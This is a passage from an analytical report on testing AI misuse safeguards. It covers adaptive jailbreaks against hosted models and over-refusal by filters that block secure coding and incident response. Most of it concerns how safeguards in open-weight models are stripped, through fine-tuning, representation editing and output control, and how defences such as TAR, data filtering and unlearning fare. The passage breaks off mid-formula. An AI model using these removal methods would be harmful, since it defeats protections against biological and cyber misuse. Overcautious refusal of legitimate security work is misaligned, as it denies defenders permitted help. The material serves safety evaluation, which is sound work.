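*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. Most of these successes took only one or two rewrites. Testers who only ran 300 prompts from a public list would have missed most of them. An outside partner found that Fable 5 resisted 30 public jailbreak techniques. That result is useful as a minimum check, but it is little evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

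In the electricity example, red-teamers got past the hosted model's safeguards once in 200 attempts. If the filter failed by chance, 0.5% is a fair estimate of the success rate. But if the tester found a method, the next attempt might also work, and the model's safety would depend on how quickly the developer noticed. The developer should therefore repeat any successful attack before reporting a rate. It should also report how many people tried, how long each spent and how long the first success took.

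### Testing after launch

For a hosted model, usage records are the main source of evidence for the monitoring that the European code requires. A filter's log records only the attacks it stopped, so the developer also needs a slower, more thorough check of the traffic that got through. Anthropic's 30-day traffic records also help it find harmless requests that its filters blocked.

Bounties and reports from outsiders can continue for as long as the product is on sale. Developers have to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has proposed rating cyber jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. Staff can raise the resulting rating but not lower it.

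The scale has the same weakness as other measures of marginal risk. A jailbreak gets a zero overall if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, including other widely available models. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would score zero now, though it would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw. This scoring is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but a harmless demonstration may not show everything a jailbreak method can get the model to do.

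Before the export controls of June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a bypass in Fable 5. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. It argued that the bypass had reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution. The evidence supports this view of the results the researchers demonstrated. Still, a developer has an interest in rating its own flaws as minor, so someone outside the company should check the rating. In this case, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so a retest after a fix has to measure false refusals too.

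When a developer gives a model new tools, it should retest the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities. In the UK institute's work on Fable 5, for example, a method for bypassing the safeguards that worked on single questions needed about two more days of development before it helped with tasks involving tools. The institute also says that letting customers fine-tune the model may introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix. The developer decides when to release these features, so it can test them first.

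Withdrawing the whole product is the least targeted response to a serious flaw. Fable 5's suspension in June cut off every user for almost three weeks. Narrower options, such as turning off one tool, make it easier to act quickly on uncertain evidence, but they cannot undo help that an attacker has already received.

In late 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic separately limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

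The reasoning is sound, because an attacker who spends ten hours finding a jailbreak gains more when the model behind the filter is more capable. Safeguards that were adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next. But the quoted statement includes no figure for the standard, such as a number of expert hours, so outsiders cannot use it to judge when the pause should end or whether a competitor's filters would pass.

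### The cost to legitimate users

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for particular groups. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, as in Anthropic's best design, and 1% of requests concern biology. If all the refused requests are about biology, the filter refuses 5% of biologists' questions. Developers should therefore publish refusal rates for the most affected professions alongside the average.

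Fable 5 was much more restrictive than this at launch. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that it rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, reported that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had deliberately widened the safety margin so that it could release the model's other capabilities sooner. That is defensible for a few weeks, but blocking secure coding also reduces safety, because secure coding makes software harder to attack.

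Developers can reduce false refusals without accepting more misuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1 are less prone to false alarms than Fable 5's were at launch, but they still trigger more often than those for the company's less capable Opus 5.

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 it was investigating an attack on its own systems that an AI agent had carried out. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines and finished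 the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

Fortune (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not name the American model that had refused. Anthropic's published categories list log analysis and incident response as benign, so under that policy such a refusal would be a mistake. But a filter can easily make this mistake, because the text of an attack looks much the same whether a defender or a criminal submits it, and the difference is in who is asking and what they have permission to do.

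Developers mainly address this problem by vetting who gets access, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. Before Fable 5's launch, about 200 organisations could use Anthropic's most capable cyber models through Project Glasswing. The company also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology filters but keep the cyber ones. OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, is to give trusted users help with more advanced security work, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

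These schemes help most when users can apply in advance. Someone dealing with an attack cannot wait for approval, and a small hospital or town council may never have applied. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training organisation, advises defenders to test a suitable open-weight model before they need one, because an exception process is not an adequate fallback. Developers could reduce the problem by approving emergency responders in advance and offering everyone else a fast approval process.

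Vetting also makes approved accounts valuable to thieves. A developer should therefore test the relaxed version as a separate product, including against an attacker who has taken over an approved user's account.

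## Why safeguards in released weights fail and how resistance is measured

Refusal training is usually the only protection left once a model's weights are public. Testers try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to remove it and how capable the model is afterward.

### Why a trained refusal is easy to remove

Most of the information in a model comes from pre-training. Refusal training happens later, uses far less data, and mainly changes which reply the model tends to give. A model that refuses a question about a dangerous virus usually still contains the information needed to answer it, so an attacker only has to weaken its tendency to refuse, which takes a much smaller change than teaching it virology.

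In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a published safeguard meant to remove harmful information from a model altogether. After they fine-tuned the protected model on 100 harmless examples, it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The examples contained none of the supposedly removed information, so that information must still have been in the weights.

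*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 recent defences against harmful fine-tuning and tested six against an attacker who took the defence into account. All six failed, and the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by 20 to 74 percentage points. The models kept their general ability in nearly all cases.

Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that if a dangerous capability is still in the weights, an adaptive attacker can find a way to unlock it. A durable safeguard might then have to remove the capability itself, which is expensive and can damage useful abilities. The six failures are a good reason to demand strong evidence from any developer who claims that a safeguard will hold while the capability remains in the weights, though they do not prove the conjecture.

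### Four classes of tampering

Attackers have four main ways to get past a safeguard in the weights. Some leave the weights unchanged, but a test of tamper resistance has to cover these too because they defeat the same safeguards.

- Further training adjusts the weights until the model stops refusing, and it can also teach the model new skills. Researchers usually count its length in steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.
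- Editing internal representations changes the patterns of activity inside the model that go with refusing. It needs no training and very little computing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that it raised the share of harmful requests answered by one defended model from 2% to 73%.
- Control of the prompt and output comes automatically with running a model on one's own machine, where no provider sets the instructions or limits what the user can do with a reply. This costs almost nothing, but Kuo and colleagues found that the simple version they tried had only a modest effect on larger models.
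- Adding outside information or tools can make up for knowledge the model lacks. Casper and colleagues cite a model trained without material on biological threats that could still answer questions about them when it had a suitable textbook or paper to read. The main cost is finding the right material, and they knew of no direct test of whether a large model without the background knowledge is worse at this.

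An attacker can combine these methods, and only one attacker has to succeed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security company 10a Labs, found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their safeguards stripped. Others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, or more than 8,000 further versions in total.

In September 2026, the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media reported that a start-up was selling access to a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, about a month after Z.AI published the weights. The start-up markets the model for work such as offensive security testing. It says the model kept its reasoning and programming abilities and still will not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

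Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but they can download a copy with the safeguards already removed. If removal costs $5,000 and a thousand people use the result, the cost is $5 per person. Doubling the cost of removal would barely affect most of them, though it might delay the first good copy. A delay of several months could be valuable if defenders used it to fix software or improve screening.

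### What a test has to measure

OpenAI's researchers measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become after skilled and expensive fine-tuning. Testing tamper resistance also requires finding the least an attacker could spend to get a dangerous model. To find it, testers have to measure the attacker's budget, the model's harmful capability after the attack, and how much general capability the model keeps.

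The budget includes data, computing power, skill and money. Most studies report training steps because these are easy to count, but Casper and colleagues note that the field has not settled on a common measure. Step counts can be misleading because each step costs more on a larger model, and because the steps may account for little of the total cost. If 5,000 steps cost $50, a safeguard that lasts ten times as long raises that cost only to $500. Collecting suitable training data or hiring someone with the skills may cost much more, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

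*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of attacks on ten models, found that the computing power needed to get past a single model's safeguards also varied between categories of harm, by up to about five times. Models with published weights therefore need separate test results for each kind of harm, just as hosted models do.

Some researchers measure a model's harmful capability by counting how often it complies with harmful requests, and others by giving it multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Neither measure shows how much the model would help someone carry out an attack, because a model can comply with every request but give wrong instructions, or answer the questions correctly but refuse harmful requests. A developer should therefore also run its own threshold tests on the tampered copy.

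General capability matters when measuring resistance because crude tampering can ruin a model. In one experiment, attackers who tried only to maximise harmful answers reduced a model's score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every request but give answers too poor to help a criminal.

Testers should try attacks stronger than the easiest one they expect. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares this to engineers designing buildings to withstand several times their normal load. Published weights also need a wide safety margin because nobody can recall them.

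### The TamperTest score

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a single number that covers the whole course of an attack. At regular intervals during harmful fine-tuning, they measure the model's safety and capability and multiply them:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Here t is the number of training steps so far. Safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. Multiplying them means that a model does well only if it is both safe and capable.

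They then integrate the score over the attack, from the start to the last step T:

tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ score(t) dt

Their published figures are all below 1, so they are in effect averages over the attack, equal to the integral divided by T. The argument for using the whole curve is that a safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that lasts 50, even if both have failed by step 500, and a measurement taken only at the end would rate them equally.

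The result can depend heavily on when the attack stops. Suppose, hypothetically, that two safeguards are tested on the same model. Safeguard A reduces the model's general capability only slightly and works well at first, but fails abruptly after 200 steps. Safeguard B reduces capability more and weakens gradually.

| Training steps | Safeguard A: safety × capability | Safeguard B: safety × capability |
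|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.68 × 0.50 = 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.66 × 0.50 = 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.32 |
| Average to step 200 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average to step 500 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

(The averages are calculated from the area under straight lines joining the measurements.) If the attacker can run only 200 steps, A is clearly better, but at 500 steps B is slightly better.

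The final averages also make the two safeguards look much more alike than they are. By step 500, the model with safeguard A answers 70% of the dangerous questions correctly, and the model with safeguard B answers 36%. An attacker who runs all 500 steps gets the final model, so how well it resisted earlier in training doesn't matter to them. A developer should therefore publish the whole curve and state the budget at which the safeguard stops being adequate.

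Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models over 500 steps, and the scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.358. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, scored highest. The lowest score was for a version of Meta's Llama 3 protected by TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a well-known defence that trains a model against simulated attacks.

TAR averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability. The dangerous questions have four possible answers, so a model guessing at random would get 25% right and score 0.75 on safety. TAR's higher score suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

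The smaller differences in the ranking mean little. Another defended version of Llama 3 scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for the undefended Llama 3.1. Changing one setting of the attack moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. Each test also used only 100 questions, so a result can easily be off by five percentage points.

A deeper problem is that the score falls if an attack wrecks the model, even though the attacker has gained nothing and the safeguard has arguably worked. The score hides an important difference by combining capability before the attack, which shows how much the safeguard degrades the model for honest users, with capability afterwards, which shows how useful the model is to the attacker.

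### TamperBench's results for 21 models

*TamperBench*, a study by Hossain, Tseng and colleagues that first appeared in February 2026, avoids that problem by counting an attack as successful only if the model remains useful. The researchers ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. For each pairing, they kept the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

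Replies to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

A model can score high after tampering even if the tampering had little effect, because its refusals were weak to begin with. One model from the French developer Mistral, for example, scored 0.64 before any attack. A useful report therefore gives the score from both before and after the attack.

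Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 with published defences. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Few developers would accept that trade-off, and their customers would probably choose a different model.

How well the defences worked depended heavily on how much training and how many harmful examples the attacker used. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, to resist a deliberately weakened attack with a short training run and few harmful examples. Against that attack, it cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence they had tuned this way left a score of 0.82 or higher. A developer could truthfully advertise the first result and still mislead readers who did not know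 how weak the attack was.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harm scores, with little loss of capability. A business that adapts a model for customer service may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to. A safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning would be worth having even if it could not stop a determined attacker, as long as the developer did not claim it could.

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no harder to tamper with. Further training on a few dozen examples brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter relatives. These results give no evidence that size alone protects a model, though they don't show what it would cost to remove the safeguards from the largest open-weight models, which are bigger still and cost more to train.

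The study tests only safeguards that make a model refuse, not models that never learned the dangerous material. The highest of its 40 measurements is also likely to be slightly too high, because each measurement is imperfect. Testers can correct for this by measuring the most harmful copy again with new questions.

The paper's assessment of defences also became less favourable. In the February abstract, Hossain and colleagues described one defence as emerging as a leader. In the version published at a conference in August, they instead concluded that current defences largely fail when attackers search systematically for good settings.

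### Attacks that need no training

Many defences aim to make harmful fine-tuning slow, difficult or destructive. They don't help much if an attacker can restore harmful behaviour without fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with two attacks that need few resources, one that edits the model's internal representations and one that relies on controlling its output. Their main targets were TAR and SEAM. SEAM is supposed to make a model useless if someone retrains it for harm.

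The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answered before and after the editing attack, for three public sets of requests.

| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often before the attack but offered little protection afterwards. TAR did better, but its advantage is uncertain because the paper gives its HarmBench result as 33% in one place and 77% in another. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge to 47%, from 68% without an added defence. The editing attack changed the models' scores on this test by at most 1.5 percentage points.

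Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it, so these percentages can overstate what a single variant achieves. They are a fair measure of what an attacker working alone could get, because that person can try many variants and keep the best answer. Someone who wants to share a single stripped copy has to choose one variant. With one variant chosen in advance, the attack on SEAM succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests. Ten variants chosen in advance recovered about 85% of the full effect on average.

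In a further experiment, TAR reduced the success of harmful fine-tuning from 77% to 50%, but the editing attack still succeeded 83% of the time. A developer that tested only fine-tuning would have reported this improvement and missed the easier attack.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports similar attacks on three other models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a version of Llama 3.2 with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, whose developers built safety measures into pre-training. The researchers tampered with the models in two ways that required no training, one based on control of prompts and output and the other on internal representations. Harmful responses increased substantially. The SafeLM results suggest that the weakness is not limited to defences added after pre-training. However, all three models are small, with at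 most 9 billion parameters.

### Why earlier claims failed retesting

Researchers who build defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the most resistance anyone could confirm was several hundred steps. Qi and colleagues investigated why such results differ by retesting two defences, TAR and RepNoise (the safeguard that had failed after training on 100 harmless examples). Most of their attacks were of kinds that the original researchers had said the defences could withstand.

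Chance explained part of the difference. The original tests of RepNoise used the training examples in a fixed order for each attack. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the most harmful of the five results was almost the same as for a model with no defence. In the original tests of TAR, two attacks failed completely and a third raised the model's score on dangerous biology questions to about 45%. In five new runs of each attack, the highest score was above 60% for all three, close to the original model's score.

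A single test run is weak evidence that a safeguard resists attack. If an attack works one time in five, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker can try again.

The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training program instead of the creators' own code. Small changes to the settings had a similar effect. They also found that TAR resisted some attacks largely by making the first few steps of training unstable, and they used this finding to design a test that it consistently failed. An attacker could study a published defence in the same way.

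Some results depended on how the testers asked the questions. A model trained with an early version of TAR scored about 25% on dangerous biology questions, no better than guessing, when the testers used the standard format and looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they used the model's normal chat format and read its full replies, the score rose above 45% without any tampering. The model had kept much of the knowledge it appeared to have lost. A later version fixed this flaw but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

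The choice of test questions can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the original RepNoise evaluation, about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence. A good result on those questions does not show that the model would refuse new ones.

The TAR paper tested 28 variations of fine-tuning and reported the mean result in its main table, which hid the most serious failure. The paper had found that one cheap form of fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but this form accounted for only two of the 28 variations. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model answering 25% of the dangerous questions correctly and two raise that to 65%. The average is 28%, which makes the defence look almost completely successful, although an attacker could defeat it with either of those two attacks.

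Qi and colleagues object mainly to claims about the two defences that go further than the tests support. They do not conclude that the defences are worthless. TAR made some attacks harder, and either method might improve.

### What a credible test report contains

Other industries already certify protection that a determined attacker can eventually defeat. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which means that it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe is unbreakable. A developer could describe a model's safeguards in the same way, but the claim would be useful only if the test report included:

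- the attacker it assumes, including their time, money, data and skill, and the classes of tampering they can use;
- results for each of those classes, at several budgets up to the stated limit, with cheap attacks that need no training among them;
- attacks by people who know how the safeguard works and have tried to defeat it, using well-tested software;
- the number of runs and settings tried, with the worst result as well as the average;
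- the same attacks on the same model without the safeguard, to show how much difference it makes;
- general capability before and after the attack, and how often the protected model refuses harmless requests;
- separate results for each kind of harm, using more than one question format and questions that did not appear in the safeguard's training;
- for any claim that the model has lost dangerous knowledge, its results after further training on unrelated, harmless data.

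Testing every combination of attack and setting would be too expensive, so a developer can limit its claim to what it has tested. It should also commission at least some of the attacks from people who did not build the safeguard, because outside testers have often found much less resistance than a defence's creators reported.

The electricity example shows what such a report might support. Without safeguards, that model reached the control systems in 20% of attempts, above the threshold of 10%. Suppose the developer adds a new safeguard to the weights, explains it to two outside teams, and gives each team $20,000 and a month to defeat it by any of the four classes of tampering. The developer then runs 200 new attempts with the most dangerous copy that either team produced. Eight succeed, or 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 8%. The copy's general programming ability is almost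 unchanged, so the tampering did not fail merely because it damaged the model.

These figures are invented, and none of the defences in the studies above has come close to such a result. A developer that did achieve it could reasonably state that the safeguard had kept the model below the threshold against two informed teams with that budget. The developer would need a larger test to make the same claim about an attacker with $200,000, and would have to repeat the test when someone published a better attack.

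## Building safeguards that are harder to remove

Most of the defences that outsiders have broken were added to models that already knew the dangerous material. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning that material by filtering it out of the training data. The developer must then choose the data months before anyone can test the finished model, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from scratch.

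### Filtering hazardous text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of this approach. They trained several language models from scratch that differed mainly in whether the training data included text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

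Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms that often appear in biothreat-related papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The second stage, a small classifier, checks the rest and removes those that look dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

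Both versions discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the filter's precision at 44%, so more than half of the text it removed was harmless. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

On the standard set of four-option questions about dangerous biology, a model can get 46% right just by choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the remaining four-option questions, the filtered models showed less knowledge of dangerous biology than an unprotected model but more than one with the best safeguards added after training.

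The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text and found that these models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

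This is the best result so far for any safeguard in released weights, but the attack was inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such run at about $50 and estimate that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, but they think the data may be the real obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers, part of a wider set of data and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to produce. Those papers are also a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which might be harder to collect. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker needs, or how good it has to be.

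Filtering training data creates a risk, because the removed documents are close to an ideal data set for undoing the filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they removed. A developer that filters its data should protect the removed documents about as carefully as it protects unreleased weights.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from summaries of research papers. When given the relevant summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. This weakness matters a great deal for open weights because anyone running a downloaded model can attach a search tool or a folder of papers.

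O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model may add little, since the attacker could read the papers themselves. That argument is more convincing when the attacker needs to look up a fact than when they need to plan a project. A beginner may have the right paper and not understand it, and explaining difficult papers is one of the things language models do best.

Circuit breaking helped with this problem. Models that had it struggled to answer even when given the summary, and combining it with filtering gave better overall protection than either method alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker who can do one can probably do the other, so a developer should not count the need for both as two independent barriers.

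The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This didn't make them reliably safer than filtering alone, and it often improved their scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because it made them more familiar with biology in general.

### Whether filtering works in other models

Several teams studied filtering in 2026 using smaller language models than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They mainly contributed evidence about how the effect of filtering changes with model size.

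In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small are too weak to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their best method, token filtering, hid individual medical words and phrases, whereas document filtering discarded whole documents. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better in larger models. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but not of unrelated subjects.

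This study also addressed the common worry that a filtered model may not understand a dangerous subject well enough to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that filters whole documents should therefore check that the model can still tell which questions to refuse.

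*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters, using real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the excluded subjects while keeping up on everything else. The researchers fine-tuned them on about half a million tokens, a small fraction of the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, and expected a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the missing ability.

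The least encouraging results come from models trained on protein sequences instead of text, which scientists use for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viruses and about as well on others. Fine-tuning then restored the largest model's lost performance for between $47 and $79. The cost of collecting data might protect a language model, but it hardly applied here because the missing sequences came from a public database.

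An average can also make this kind of filter look more comprehensive than it is. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, performance on some other families barely changed. Developers should check that their filters work on the particular threats they worry about.

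It is unclear how much fine-tuning it would take to reverse a filter in a frontier model. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning, both in total and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as models grew. The studies used different kinds of models and scaled training with model size differently, so neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how much fine-tuning a model hundreds of times larger would need.

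There is little evidence from much larger models, but Casper and colleagues note that filtering did not work well for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how or how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell whether the model's size or the filter caused the poor result. Larger models may also need stricter filters if they learn more from each dangerous document that gets through.

### Confining or suppressing knowledge during pre-training

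Filtering depends on correctly labelling billions of documents. Some researchers have tried to make training more tolerant of labelling errors by storing dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can later delete.

In Roland and colleagues' version, the model has a main section and a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the main section, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. The developer deletes that module before releasing the weights. The same training run can produce a hosted model that keeps the module for vetted users. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects.

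This approach is most useful when many labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, filtered models were as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The model with its modules deleted was only as good as an ordinary model that had completed 60%. This is probably because once a module has started to specialise in virology, it also stores much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

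Deleting part of a model does not seem to remove knowledge more durably than good filtering does. Shilov and colleagues used a similar technique to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for their strict filter. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million. The technique also slowed the learning of everything else by about 6%.

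Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the filtered-out documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring medical ability then took 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone. General ability hardly changed, though the model lost some knowledge of biology.

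Restoring the suppressed model took about 2.1 million tokens of medical text, roughly 20 times the 100,000 or so needed to restore the filtered one. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or perhaps fifteen novels, which is very little for anyone able to fine-tune a model. The advantage grew quickly with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model, so the method is worth testing in a larger one. So far, though, only its designers have reported attacks on it, and those attacks used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material.

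### Unlearning and the knowledge it leaves behind

Once a developer has trained its model, it can no longer filter the training data, but it can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. One of the simplest forms trains the model to give low probability to correct answers on the forbidden subject. A widely used alternative, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when the model reads dangerous text, so that later parts of the model receive no meaningful information. On other text, RMU keeps the activity close to what it was before unlearning.

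Unlearning does little damage to a model's other abilities and looks effective until someone attacks the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model's score on dangerous biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on other subjects fell by only 1.5 percentage points. After fine-tuning attacks, the biology score averaged 57.7%.

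That recovery alone does not prove that the model had kept the knowledge, because it might have relearned it from the relevant text used in the attacks. Comparing unlearned models with ones that never had the knowledge gives better evidence. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model that had unlearned biology recovered it with about a seventh of the text that a strictly filtered model needed. Even clearer evidence comes from the defence described earlier that failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

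*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, offers an explanation: safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it. Unlearning seems to work in much the same way.

Unlearning can still be useful in a hosted model, where nobody outside the company can fine-tune freely. A developer that releases a model's weights shouldn't say unlearning has removed knowledge unless the model has passed the tests for removal set out earlier.

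### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, a method Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to resist attacks on its safeguards. During training, it repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that the next attack will be less effective. Earlier methods made a model safe without training it to withstand such attacks.

The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. Each round then has four steps:

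1. Make a copy of the current model and fine-tune it on harmful data, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop, and it lasts 64 steps.
2. Measure how dangerous the attacked copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would be less dangerous, while keeping the original useful. This is the outer update.
4. Discard the copy and start again.

For dangerous knowledge, the researchers ran 750 rounds. The method looks for the weights θ that minimise this sum:

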